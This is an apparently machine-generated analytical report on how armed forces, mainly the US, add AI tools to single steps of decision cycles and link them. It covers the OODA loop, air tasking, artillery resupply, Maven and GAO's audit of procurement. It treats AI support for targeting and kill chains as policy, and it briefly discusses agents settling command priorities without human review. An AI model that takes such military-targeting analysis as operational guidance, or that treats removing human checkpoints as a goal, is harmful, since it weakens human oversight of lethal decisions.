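# AI tools for single steps of military decision-making, and how armed forces join them together

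## Military decision cycles and the AI tools used in them

In military decision-making, a commander and staff find out what is happening, decide what it means, choose what to do, give orders and check the result. Forces repeat this sequence, usually called the decision cycle, at every level from an artillery battery to a theatre headquarters. They are now adding AI to the cycle one step at a time. One tool finds vehicles in aerial images, another merges reports, and another proposes plans or drafts orders. Different companies often build these tools and different offices buy them, so armed forces have to work out how to pass the output of one tool to the next.

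In many US headquarters, staff move data between systems by hand. Data come into a large operations centre from many systems, on many displays. Analysts read and assess them, then type what matters into yet another system. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, calls this "swivel chair" analysis in its report *Defense Command and Control* (2025). Analysts retype the data because two systems may hold data at different levels of secrecy or store the same fact in different formats. Officials at US Central Command told GAO that planners also used to work by hand, getting information from the operations staff, collecting supply information separately from the logistics staff, and combining the two in documents and slides to see whether a plan was feasible.

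Retyping reports to move them between systems is slow, and it leaves AI tools unable to sort data they cannot access. But the analyst who retypes a report also reads it, which can serve as a check. Connecting the systems directly removes that check unless someone deliberately adds one back.

### The OODA loop

Command and control is a commander's exercise of authority over assigned forces, together with the people and systems that support it. The best-known model comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot, who divided the decision cycle into four steps: observe, orient, decide, and act. In the briefing slides collected in Air University's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, Boyd equates this "OODA loop" with the command and control process.

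*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes the supply of ammunition to artillery units, a process that illustrates the steps well. To observe, the staff collects reports from each unit on the rounds it holds, how fast it is using them and what it expects to need over the next 24 to 72 hours. To orient, the staff works out which unit will run short first, given the missions ahead, and which reports to believe, since these reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. To decide, a commander approves an order and a plan for moving the ammunition. The trucks then set off, which is the act step. The next reports show whether the plan worked, and the cycle begins again.

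Boyd called orientation "the most important part of the OODA loop" because it shapes how people observe, decide and act. By orientation he meant people's picture of the world, formed by inheritance, culture, experience and the circumstances unfolding around them. For example, a supply officer who has learned that one battalion always reports late will observe differently, looking for other evidence of its stocks before deciding anything.

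One of Boyd's examples, taken from the historian Martin van Creveld, is the Israeli general Yeshayahu Gavish in the war of June 1967. Gavish had the normal reports, a radio link to three divisional commanders, air reconnaissance passed on from the rear, and staff officers in half-tracks who followed two of the divisions and reported what they saw. He also listened in on his subordinates' radio networks, which once let him correct an "entirely false" impression of the battle forming at a subordinate headquarters. If that headquarters had only worked faster, it would have acted on the false impression sooner.

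Many officers nevertheless took a simpler lesson from Boyd, that the side that completes the loop faster wins. Brown and Osinga (2025), in *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals*, trace this version into official policy, where the US Joint Chiefs of Staff promised "OODA-loop dominance" in 1996. This reading has some basis in Boyd's own work. In 1975 he was trying to explain why one fighter prototype had clearly beaten another when the performance charts predicted a close contest. The winner could switch manoeuvres more quickly, and Boyd generalised directly from this to war as a whole, arguing that a force should operate at a faster tempo than its enemy.

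Boyd's later work puts more weight on adaptation. Brown and Osinga explain that what matters is tempo relative to the opponent and the ability to vary it, but that neither helps much if a force has misread the situation. They accept the "faster loop" as a fair account of Boyd only at the tactical level. In *The OODA Loop and the Half-Beat*, the Canadian officer Alastair Luft (2023) argues from history that many battles would have ended differently if the fastest side always won.

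### Whether one pilot's loop fits many headquarters

Unlike a fighter pilot, who usually has one opponent to think about, an army has hundreds of people making different decisions at once. Brown and Osinga report the criticism of the British officer J. P. Storr, who asserted that OODA loops do not exist in real command because many decision processes run simultaneously at different levels. In *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, Daniels (2021) applies the same doubt to AI. Once a model includes several operators, each in a loop with its own pace, it describes a system of interdependent parts, and the number of vulnerable points grows with the system's size. Daniels also thinks that talk of "outpacing" an enemy's loop encourages planners to assume that the enemy decides as they do. The Marine Corps Association's *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy* also acknowledges the difficulty of scaling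 the loop, though it otherwise defends Boyd against his harshest critic.

The objection seems right about pace, since military processes run on different timescales. Ammunition planners look up to three days ahead. The US air tasking cycle, which turns a commander's guidance into a day's air missions, takes roughly 72 hours, while an air-defence crew may have only minutes. A tool that speeds up one of these processes doesn't speed up the others and may strain them. For example, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that AI has made it possible for US Army artillery to respond much faster, so the guns will run out of ammunition quickly unless resupply also gets faster.

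Boyd's defenders can point out that the sketch he finished in 1995 has feedback between the steps, unlike the familiar diagram of four arrows in a circle. The appendix to Air University's edition also describes the process as nonlinear. This answers the complaint that the model is too simple for one mind or one organisation, but the model still leaves out things a planner with several headquarters needs to know, such as who waits for whom, or whose picture of the situation prevails when two staffs disagree.

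The loop is still useful as a list of jobs. For any AI tool, one can ask which job it does, what it needs from the previous job, and what feedback shows whether it was right. Many headquarters will have many loops, and the connections between them need as much attention as the loops themselves. Boyd saw part of this problem. After a run of American failures, including the evacuation of Saigon, he complained that the institutional response was to ask for more sensors, computers and communications, tied into one giant system. But he also included "islands of disconnected effort" in his list of harmful arrangements. In the transcripts in Brown and Osinga, he describes visiting MITRE, a research organisation that worked on command systems, and telling its engineers that they were designing wiring. He says he asked how they knew they had designed the right system if they did not understand command,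 and they answered that they really did not know. He advised trying designs on the people who would have to use them.

### The kinds of tool and where they fit

In this report, a component is one AI tool that does one step of a decision cycle. A chain is a sequence of components and people, each using what the one before produced. Six kinds of component cover most of the work in a decision cycle.

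Image recognition tools are used in the observation step. They label objects in satellite or drone images, for example "truck" at a certain position, usually with a confidence score, but they do not determine why the truck is there.

Data merging and summary begin in observation and end in orientation. A merging tool must determine whether two reports concern the same truck or two trucks, and a summary tool must leave some information out. Both therefore shape the commander's picture of the situation before the commander sees it. In *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*, Raska (2025) places data fusion and pattern recognition under "orient". Raska warns of a "digital fog of war", in which several AI systems of varying reliability reinterpret nearly every event and people lose track of the real situation. This is a forecast, but it has a clear mechanism,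 since a reader of the final summary cannot tell which system introduced a doubtful detail.

Course-of-action generation comes between orienting and deciding. A course of action is one of several proposed plans from which a commander may choose. The US military's requirements for CJADC2, its concept for sharing command data across services and with allies, list twelve functions. According to GAO, one of them is to generate relevant courses of action and "select optimal courses". That wording calls for some caution, because a plan is optimal only by some measure, such as speed or expected losses, and whoever sets the measure has made a good part of the decision.

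Matching resources to tasks is a more settled technical problem. The tool takes a list of tasks, a list of trucks, aircraft or crews, and the limits on what each can do, then searches for the assignment that best meets a stated goal, such as the shortest total delivery time. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco compare this to how parcel companies use algorithms to schedule deliveries on a huge scale every day. The comparison is better evidence that the mathematics works than that armed forces would get similar results, because a parcel company knows where its vans are and its roads are not under attack. *Beyond Targeting* itself finds that the main obstacle is getting the data, much of which is in the slides and spreadsheets of individual units.

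Acting begins with drafting orders. Some military orders follow a rigid format because other machines will read them, and ordinary software can fill those in. A language model may help with instructions for people, which are less regular in format. The same step can include sending the order. For example, the Maven Smart System, the Palantir-built platform that the US military uses to combine data, plan, and manage targets, passes fire orders to artillery units once a human has approved them.

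The last step in the cycle is assessing the results. AI tools compare mission reports and new images with the outcome the commander wanted, and their findings inform the next round of observation. Errors in assessment are hard to catch because this step would normally reveal errors made in the others.

An AI decision support system is software that uses AI to gather, interpret and present information for a human decision. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco reserve the term for systems that take in many kinds of data, produce information suited to each user, let users build their own displays, automate steps that carry out a decision, share their information, and exchange data directly with existing systems. An image classifier on its own would not qualify, though it may well be part of a system that does.

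### Narrow by design and narrow by role

Components that do equally small jobs can be narrow by design or narrow by role. An image classifier is narrow by design because it is trained to label pictures and can do nothing else. A scheduling algorithm is narrow in the same way. A large language model can summarise, plan, translate and write computer code, but it is narrow by role when the surrounding software gives it intelligence reports, prompts it only to shorten them and withholds access to everything else.

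A classifier tends to go wrong when the world stops resembling its training data. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the classic example of a tank detector trained on winter or European scenes and then used in a desert, and they note that classifiers can report a wrong answer with high confidence. A language model can hallucinate, writing fluent sentences with no basis in the documents it received. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose keeping language models in tightly limited roles, such as preparing versions of documents for partner nations with the secret parts removed. This is sensible, but the applications they propose are designs for systems that do not yet exist, so nobody has measured the benefit. Even a limited role can carry a large risk, because leaving one secret sentence in the partner's version would disclose it.

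A language model limited to one step may be able to write plans once somebody changes its instructions and permissions, whereas getting plans from a classifier would require building another tool. Anyone assessing a language model used this way should therefore ask who can make that change and who would notice. They should also ask which underlying model the product uses, because two products with different names, one summarising reports and the other drafting orders, may run on the same general model and share its weaknesses.

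### What "separately built and sourced" means

Components are separately built and sourced when different organisations make them, buy them, supply their data, update them or set their security rules. These differences often occur together but do not have to, and each causes a different kind of problem.

Developers design their systems differently, and some let outsiders connect to them more than others do. GAO lists proprietary designs among the reasons US military systems have difficulty exchanging data. Military offices also have different needs, and each purchase can make sense for the office that made it. US Transportation Command has a logistics dashboard, Northern Command has an AI-based decision support system for watching its own region, and the Army, Navy and Air Force each run their own programme to connect command data.

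Data on the same subject can differ between organizations and between tools. Combatant commands, which direct US operations in a region or a field such as transport, told GAO that they manage data differently from the intelligence agencies. An image tool and a planning tool may both have an entry for "bridge", but in the image tool it may mean a structure seen from above, and in the planning tool a crossing that can bear a certain load.

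These tools may be updated on very different schedules. The XVIII Airborne Corps, a large Army formation, reported 62 software updates in ten months of a deployment, about one every five days. The Air Force has produced its daily air orders with the same standard system for decades, adding newer tools around it. When one component changes weekly and another it connects to does not, someone has to check after each change that the two still work together. Even when people have access to a shared file, classification rules or poor communications may force them to edit separate copies.

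The separation between tools is thus a matter of degree, and who supplied them is a poor guide to it. Two copies of one company's product can diverge if two commands load them with different data and update them at different times, while tools from rival companies can work closely together if their buyers have made them use the same definitions.

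## Choosing which steps to give to an AI tool

An armed force can't add AI to every step at once, and AI helps some steps far more than others for the same effort. In *Beyond Targeting*, a July 2026 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco look for processes that take a lot of data, coordination and staff time. Among these, they give priority to those that set the pace of an operation, because everyone else has to wait for them.

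This test estimates how much a force could gain from a tool, but it doesn't show whether a machine can do the work well. Choosing a campaign's objectives, for instance, takes plenty of data, meetings and staff hours, and everyone waits for the result, but few officers would give the job to software.

### Good data and clear judgement

*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction here means using available information to fill in what is missing, such as recognising a vehicle in a picture or forecasting when a unit will run out of shells. Judgement means deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. For armed forces, this includes setting objectives and the rules of engagement, which limit what a force may do to reach those objectives.

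Machine learning has made prediction easier. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect this to raise the demand for judgement, just as cheaper bread leads people to buy more butter. A machine can take over a whole step only if it has enough good data and people can write down the judgement beforehand. In medicine, for example, some diagnoses lead to one clear treatment, so a developer could build the treatment into the software. But the right treatment for diabetes or depression varies with the patient, so a doctor still has to decide each time.

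On this view, logistics and administration look most suitable for automation because they have plentiful data and clear goals. Intelligence and planning also have plentiful data but require harder judgements, so people should work with the machine and check its output. Strategy and command usually require hard judgements from poor data, and Goldfarb and Lindsay leave them to people. They see the greatest danger from automation where the goal is clear but the data are poor, because a machine may then act efficiently on false information, for example by firing on the wrong people.

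Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) warn in *Prediction and Judgment* that good data and clear judgement may both be scarce in war. An enemy who learns what a system predicts well also has a reason to act differently so that its predictions fail. A step that passes the test in peacetime may therefore fail it soon after fighting starts.

Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument is partly out of date, because they wrote about AI as a prediction machine and current language models will readily propose objectives or rank plans. The distinction between prediction and judgement therefore no longer shows what software can produce. It is still useful for identifying what someone with authority has to decide or approve, since a model's list of priorities, however fluent, has no authority until the commander adopts it.

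### The air tasking cycle, stage by stage

The air tasking cycle is the larger of the two cases in *Beyond Targeting*. Its main product is the air tasking order, which assigns every air mission for a 24-hour period. Planners count the hours backwards from the start of that period.

| Stage | Hours before execution | Main product | Role for AI, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco |
|---|---|---|---|
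| Objectives and guidance | 72–60 | Air operations directive | Outside the study |
| Target development | 60–36 | Ranked target list | High value: one shared data system |
| Weapon choice | Within 48–18 | Inputs to the battle plan | Gathers information; people choose |
| Allocation | Within 48–18 | Master air attack plan | High value: automatic scheduling |
| Order production | 18–12 | Air tasking order and related instructions | High value: automatic drafting |
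| Execution | 0 onwards | The missions themselves | Outside the study |
| Assessment | During and after execution | Reports on results | Outside the study |

The lengths of the planning stages add up to 72 hours only by coincidence, because a 12-hour overlap offsets a 12-hour gap. Weapon choice begins 12 hours before target development ends, and 12 hours pass between the release of the order and the first missions. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that AI would speed up steps that now take 60 of the 72 hours, but they appear to have added the lengths of the stages, which counts the overlap twice. Those steps run from 60 hours before execution to 12 hours before, which is 48 hours.

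In target development, staff at several commands propose and rank targets, mostly in spreadsheets and slides that soon stop matching, and the mismatches can be deadly. If new information moves a building from the target list to the no-strike list, an office with an outdated copy may still plan to hit it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want one system that shows every command the current list. That would be an improvement, though a well-run database would provide much of the benefit even without AI.

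Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco are more cautious about weapon choice. They doubt that a tool could reliably do the planners' job of matching each target with a weapon and with aircraft that can deliver it. They would have it show planners which weapons, aircraft, crews and fuel are available, so that staff no longer have to ask each unit.

Allocation fits all the planned missions together so that no aircraft, crew or tanker has two jobs at once. A cycle routinely handles hundreds of targets. Parcel companies already solve this scheduling problem, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco call AI tools ideally suited to it. The judgement involved is also fairly clear, because commanders have already ranked the targets and the scheduler applies their ranking to every mission.

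The weak point in allocation is the data. *Beyond Targeting* gives the example of a scheduler that finds two suitable aircraft and two available pilots but has no record of whether those pilots are qualified to use the weapon. Their squadron keeps that information in its own files. Until squadrons share such records, allocation combines a clear goal with poor data, the combination that worries Goldfarb and Lindsay most. A force that buys the scheduler before collecting the records will get schedules that its crews can't fly.

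Order production turns the plan into call signs, radio frequencies, refuelling times and airspace rules. The work is tedious, easy to get wrong and governed by fixed rules, so it suits software well. The Air Force already has tools for parts of the cycle, though Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found none that manages all of it. They leave out execution and assessment because existing tools support both.

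### Resupplying artillery with ammunition

The other case adds the ammunition supply process described earlier to the Maven Smart System, which Army artillery units already use. Maven already holds the planned targets, which are the main information needed to forecast how much ammunition the guns will need. An Army software team is working on a digital replacement for the current stock reports. With those reports and data on depots, trucks and crews, Maven could keep a draft order up to date for a commander to review and send. Delivery planning would also need a live map of routes and threats. Army engineers are developing tools of this kind, and a scheduling program could then produce a delivery plan in minutes.

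Resupply passes the first test easily. It takes a great deal of coordination, and because the guns now fire faster, it may soon limit how much they can fire. It meets Goldfarb and Lindsay's conditions less well. They place logistics among the tasks fit for automation because peacetime bureaucracies give it an orderly structure, but a battery under fire may report late or not at all. The goal is also less clear than it looks, because when there aren't enough shells for everyone, choosing which brigade goes short is partly a decision about how to fight the battle.

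Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco therefore have the tool draft plans and the staff review them. They also point out that the staff could use the time saved to compare more alternatives or check the plan more carefully, rather than to move sooner.

### How much time a faster step saves

One tool's speed is a poor guide to the speed of the whole cycle. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco estimate that allocation now takes 12 to 18 hours and might take only a few with automatic scheduling and human review. The 12-to-18-hour figure is based on *Analyzing the Air Operations Center (AOC) Air Tasking Order (ATO) Process*, a 2005 study by three Air Force majors, Conner, Lambertson and Roberson. They assembled a timetable from the notional times in Air Force manuals, with help from experienced planners. They assumed a large war with 600 flights a day, full staffing and working computer systems.

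Suppose that AI tools cut allocation from 15 hours, the middle of the range, to 3, and order production from 6 hours to 1. The two steps then run five and six times faster. But if both lie on the critical path, the longest sequence of steps in which each must wait for the one before, the whole cycle gets 17 hours shorter, falling from 72 hours to 55, a cut of only 24 percent.

Engineers call the general rule Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a fraction *p* of the total time becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

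S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here the two steps take 21 of the 72 hours, so *p* is about 0.29. The tools cut those 21 hours to 4, so *s* is 5.25. The formula gives 1.31, which is 72 divided by 55. Even if both steps took no time at all, 51 hours would remain. Scheduling now takes three hours, so making the scheduler ten times faster again would save less than three more hours.

Amdahl's law assumes that the remaining work doesn't change, but the steps in this cycle overlap, so the next improvement can save less time than expected. Suppose the force now cuts target development from 24 hours to 6. On the figures above, weapon choice takes 15 hours and starts halfway through target development, so the part of it left to do after the target list is finished grows from 3 hours to 12. Those 9 extra hours offset half of the 18 hours cut from target development, and the cycle falls from 55 hours to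 46.

When other steps speed up, weapon choice, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco would leave to experienced people, holds everyone up, and leaders will want those people to hurry. *Beyond Targeting* lists this pressure as a risk, since leaders who see information move quickly may underestimate the time and staff that a difficult judgement needs. Goldfarb and Lindsay find a similar pattern in earlier technology. Guided weapons let armed forces achieve more with fewer resources, but choosing precise targets made command more complex and added to the work of interpreting and deciding.

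Sources also disagree about why the cycle takes 72 hours. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco trace the timeline to the Vietnam War and say it has lasted because planning is complex and tools are limited. The U.S. Air Force's *Contingency and Crisis Execution* (2016) instead attributes the length to the time ground crews need to prepare aircraft and aircrews need to plan their missions and fly from distant airfields. Each explanation probably fits a different part of the cycle. Software can shorten work inside the operations centre, but it can do much less about the 12 hours between the order and the first missions. The same Air Force document gives 44 to 96 hours as the usual range for producing an order, so 72 hours was never a fixed minimum, even with older tools.

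Faster scheduling may help more by allowing later changes than by shortening the cycle. The target list closes 36 hours before execution. After that, adding a target means taking aircraft from another mission, which disrupts the plans for tankers and escorts, and planners rarely have time to work out all the consequences. *Beyond Targeting* describes how much this frustrated General Tommy Franks during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, as one of its authors saw first-hand. If allocation and order production took 4 hours instead of 21, the list could stay open until 19 hours before execution. The U.S. Air Force has a separate process for urgent targets that can respond within minutes, but commanders hold back only a few aircraft for it.

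These calculations assume that each stage always takes its planned time. Conner and colleagues compare the cycle to a factory floor, where a team can't work on parts that haven't arrived. Late work therefore delays the next team, while work finished early often sits unused until that team is ready. They note that an air planning staff can recover some lost time, so a directive issued 30 minutes late might delay the target list by only 15. Planners also have several orders in progress at once, and people may be busy with tomorrow's order when they are needed for today's. Buyers therefore need to know how often a tool will finish late, as well as how fast it runs on average.

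### Twenty people against two thousand

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco chose both cases in the hope of repeating a famous result. They write that 20 people using Maven in the XVIII Airborne Corps did targeting work that had required 2,000 during the Iraq war in 2003. The comparison comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the corps and its contractors developed Maven through the Scarlet Dragon exercises. Soldiers in these exercises practise finding, approving and engaging targets, starting with simulations and ending with live rounds fired at practice targets.

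The original wording is more careful than most later versions. Probasco writes that the corps "demonstrated an ability to match the performance" of the 2003 cell that handled urgent targets. The corps had roughly 20 people in its cell, while the 2003 cell "benefitted from" more than 2,000 staff. The 2,000 may include people who supported the 2003 cell from elsewhere, so a fair comparison would also count everyone outside the corps's cell who supported its 20 members. At least 21 companies took part in building the system, and Palantir engineers worked alongside the corps in exercises and on deployments.

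Probasco also doesn't define "performance", which could mean speed, the number of targets or the share of correct decisions. The study relies on interviews between June 2023 and February 2024 and on one exercise that the research team attended, but Probasco doesn't say which exercise produced the result. Later accounts differ on the date. *Beyond Targeting* gives 2022, while *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, places the result in the 2023–2024 exercises. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* describes the new result as a demonstration with the "same workload", although the 2003 staff covered a wide area and many targets during an actual invasion.

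The comparison also spans two decades in which much besides AI changed. Maven gave artillery staffs direct access to satellite images they could not easily get before, and it carried requests from analysts to decision-makers to firing units in one digital sequence. CSIS quotes Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, as saying that people used to spend 97 percent of their time getting the data together and 3 percent analysing it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI official, said that before Maven, people had moved detections by hand between "eight or nine systems". If these accounts are right, much of the gain came from joining the systems together, and a force that bought only the image recognition would miss that part of the gain.

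Real operations offer some further evidence. According to CSIS, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times what was possible before. War is a much harder setting than an exercise, but the figure does not show how many people did the work or how many of their decisions were wrong.

The corps's result is good evidence that a small, well-equipped cell can work very quickly in an exercise, but it doesn't establish a hundred-to-one ratio that planners could apply to air tasking or ammunition supply. Army leaders have nevertheless set a further goal of 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. If a cell of 20 split these equally, with one person on each, everyone would have 72 seconds per decision. Whether that is enough depends on how much checking people did beforehand, and staff numbers don't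 measure that.

### Several narrow tools or one general agent

So far, each tool has handled one step. A force could instead give the whole process, from guidance to orders, to a general AI agent, which is a model that plans its own actions and uses other software.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco conclude that both cases need better data, ordinary software and "scoped AI applications" rather than a massive language-model agent that "does it all". Ordinary scheduling programs already exist, so there is little reason to use a language model to create a schedule. Operators also lack tools that reliably warn them when an AI output is likely to be wrong, and the ways language models and agents fail keep changing as developers adopt new techniques. A narrow scheduler is easier to check because operators can test whether its plan gives every aircraft enough fuel.

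The case for a general agent has become stronger, however. By late 2026 leading models worked as agents, alone or in teams, and often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Instead of guessing at a schedule, such an agent could run the scheduling program, notice that a pilot's qualification was missing, ask the squadron and run the program again. It could also reduce the waiting between steps, which narrow tools don't affect and which takes up a larger share of the total time as each step gets faster (Amdahl's law). Software is a favourable test, though, because an agent can run the program and see at once whether it works, while an agent that plans air missions can't see whether its plan works until the aircraft have flown.

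Official US policy leans towards redesigning the whole process. In a strategy issued in January, the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War (2026), told its staff to consider how they would have designed their workflows if current AI had existed then. It wants new models in use within 30 days of their public release, and accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". One of its projects, Agent Network, is to develop agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where the kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it.

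But the same strategy requires modular systems, whose parts another company can replace without help from the main contractor. That requirement is hard to reconcile with a single agent that does everything, but Agent Network doesn't appear to be a single agent. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* announces a network of agents that builds on work by Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra. The agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options within seconds, while commanders make every decision. The announcement promises rigorous testing but gives no results, so it shows what the department wants but doesn't yet show how well the agents work.

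In practice, armed forces have to decide how many steps one agent may carry out before a person looks at the result. The air tasking cycle has natural stopping points at the target list, the attack plan and the order, and a commander can still change a priority at each one. An agent that went from guidance to finished order in one run would have to settle those priorities itself, perhaps without anyone noticing that there had been a choice. Keeping the three documents and having people read them uses up some of the time that the agent saves.

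Within those limits, a mix of narrow tools and a general agent looks better than either alone. Allocating resources and formatting orders follow rules that a program can check, so they suit narrow tools. A general agent could track down missing records, explain how a late change would affect other missions, and prepare alternatives for staff to compare. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco agree with the Pentagon more than their warning suggests. They think a new system must support existing procedures to be adopted, but they also write that faster processes rarely improve operations much unless decision roles and human oversight also change.

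The 30-day rule for new models is another reason to limit how many steps an agent works on. When a force replaces the model behind a narrow summary tool, it has to recheck the summaries and whatever depends on them, but if an agent works on every step, the force has to recheck the whole cycle. The next model may arrive before those checks are finished.

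## Buying tools from many suppliers

A headquarters that needs a scheduler, a drafting tool and an agent to track down missing records rarely buys all three itself. In the United States, the departments of the Army, Navy and Air Force train and equip forces and receive most of the equipment budget. The combatant commands have smaller budgets and their own needs. An operations centre may therefore run some tools its service bought, others its command bought, and a few its staff wrote.

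Purchases can become fragmented even when they all come from one company. Before the U.S. Army signed an enterprise contract with Anduril, which makes drones and command software, the Pentagon was managing more than 120 separate procurement actions for the company's products. The new contract puts these purchases under one set of terms and ends the extra charges the government paid when it bought Anduril's products through another contractor.

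Each contract sets its own terms for what the government may do with the software and data. Each tool also needs security approval from an authorising official, who accepts the risk of running it on a particular network. If two tools have different authorising officials, both officials may have to agree before the tools can exchange data.

Local units also buy or build their own tools, because planners begin drafting budgets two years ahead and a unit with an urgent problem can't wait that long. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that many US units are acquiring and trying out AI decision support systems in this way. They think this helps innovation but makes coordination and control harder.

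### GAO's audit of the US effort

The GAO audit that described "swivel chair" analysis ran from December 2022 to April 2025. GAO wanted to know how the Pentagon defined CJADC2 and tracked spending on it, and whether the Pentagon could get existing systems to share data. GAO staff read classified and unclassified plans, analysed the wording of briefings and requirements, and interviewed officials from the Joint Staff, the services, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office and all 11 combatant commands.

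GAO found that the Pentagon had no framework for guiding this spending or measuring progress, although it had started the effort in 2019 and had requested more than $1.4 billion for it in fiscal year 2025. The team in charge had written strategies, campaign plans and technical designs, but Air Force officials and some commands said these hadn't changed how they thought about command and control. Several commands couldn't explain how their own projects contributed to the effort.

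GAO lists separate data-sharing projects at eight of the commands. Central Command and European Command each have a system for sharing information with allies and partners. They may have good reasons for having separate systems, but without a common framework nobody can easily judge whether both are worth paying for.

GAO also found that organisations weren't learning enough from each other. The Chief Digital and AI Office had run twelve experiments, about one every three months, that combined existing data in new ways. Central Command reported that tools from one experiment let it identify and act on ten times as many targets in a day. But few lessons reached the rest of the Pentagon, and officers of the XVIII Airborne Corps said that the lack of written guidelines made their approach hard to copy. Offices may therefore pay to solve problems that others have already solved.

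Officials often classify command data so strictly that allies, and sometimes other US organisations, can't see them. The leaders of the CJADC2 effort told GAO that this and several other problems were beyond their authority.

GAO made three recommendations to the Secretary of Defense:

- set up a framework that guides investment and tracks progress toward CJADC2
- collect the lessons of experiments and operations and share them across the department
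- identify, assess and address the main obstacles

The Pentagon accepted the second and third recommendations. It accepted the first only in part, replying that its existing process for reviewing related programmes as a group would meet the same need once it matured. GAO agreed that this could largely work if the process included clear guidance and a way to measure progress. In July 2026, fifteen months after the audit, GAO still listed all three recommendations as open. The Pentagon may have done some of the work, but GAO had not yet confirmed enough action to close them.

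The audit is strong evidence about how the Pentagon organises its buying, since GAO spoke to every combatant command. It is weaker evidence about the consequences, because GAO didn't estimate how much money the separate projects wasted or how many decisions they delayed. GAO also finished the audit before Maven spread rapidly in 2026.

### The Air Force's air-planning tools

Air planning shows this kind of buying within one operations centre. The standard system for producing daily air orders is the Theater Battle Management Core System (TBMCS), which the Air Force first fielded in 2000–2001. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco searched public sources for efforts to improve or replace it and found seven.

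| Tool | Job | Maker, where named | In use with live data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBMCS | Produces the attack plan and air orders | Lockheed Martin | Yes, the current standard |
| ATOMS | Modernises older TBMCS planning applications | Lockheed Martin | Apparently not |
| KRADOS | Cloud-based suite meant to replace TBMCS and ATOMS | Kessel Run, an Air Force software team | Yes, at selected centres |
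| ATOPS | Creates daily air tasking and airspace orders | BAE Systems | Apparently not |
| AOC-Anywhere | Links experimental models and applications to live data | Raft | Apparently not |
| ARTIV | Speeds up airlift planning | Not named | Apparently not |
| Puckboard | Schedules crews | Not named | Apparently not |
| Intelligent Pairing Assistant | Matches intelligence requests with aircraft and sensors | Not named | Apparently not |

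As far as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco know, KRADOS is the only one of the seven that exchanges live data with real operations centres. The centre that plans US air operations in the Middle East first used it operationally in 2021. It is puzzling that they exclude ATOMS, because they also write that Lockheed Martin deployed it in the early 2010s. They relied on public sources, so they may have missed classified or very recent connections.

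These tools had several buyers. Pacific Air Forces hired Raft, ARTIV was for Air Mobility Command, and the Air Force Research Laboratory published a report on the pairing assistant. Each tool meets a real need, but when a planning tool lacks live data, staff have to transfer information in and out by hand. Thirteen years after the laboratory's January 2013 report on deploying the pairing assistant, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found no sign that any centre was using the assistant with live data.

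Missing connections also make the tools less useful to each other. A crew-scheduling tool such as Puckboard would be a natural place to keep the pilot qualifications that an allocation program needs, but the program can use them only if somebody has paid to connect the two. A contract for a new tool should therefore specify which systems the tool must exchange data with and who pays to connect them.

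### Thirty-three applications in two weeks

US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo worldwide, built many tools of its own but avoided the same scattered collection. When the war with Iran began in February 2026, its leaders moved data scientists and engineers from their own building to the operations centre floor. In *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026), Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, says they produced roughly 33 applications in the first two weeks. Operators brought them problems, and Samuelson wanted a first working version within 24 hours.

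One application searched incoming State Department cables and summarised those that might affect the command, for example by restricting flights over a country. Another gave the commander a morning summary of the last day's movements, including how many were late. Samuelson said the morning summary took about 15 seconds, compared with hours of work by a team of four or five people. Samuelson gave no figures for how often a summary was wrong or left out an important cable.

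All the applications ran inside the Maven Smart System, so they could use the same data about aircraft and cargo from the first day. This avoided the main problem with the Air Force's tools, because developers didn't have to negotiate a new connection for each application.

The drawback is that the applications now depend on Maven. They use Palantir's Ontology, a data model that links records to real things such as aircraft and bases. If Transportation Command left Maven, it could take its data along but would probably have to rebuild much of the software. Some of the wartime prototypes are still in use, and leaving becomes more expensive as more of them become part of the daily routine.

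### Three ways to buy

A force can buy from many competing suppliers and require open interfaces, which are connections any supplier may use without a rival's permission. It can also put everyone on one platform, or choose a platform and fill it with other companies' tools.

Buying from many suppliers is attractive partly because software changes so fast. Brigadier General Michael Kaloostian, who helps lead the Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) project, told companies that NGC2 "will never be finished" and that the Army couldn't do it alone, according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders encourage industry to 'bring your core strength'*. With open interfaces, a small company can sell one good tool without building a whole command system, and a unit can start using the tool soon after it passes security checks. Competition also keeps prices down. GAO has found that depending on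 one supplier can make software licences much more expensive.

Using several suppliers can also make a force more resilient. If one company's product has a security hole, or the company fails or withdraws, the other products can keep working. This benefit is smaller when several products use the same language model or cloud.

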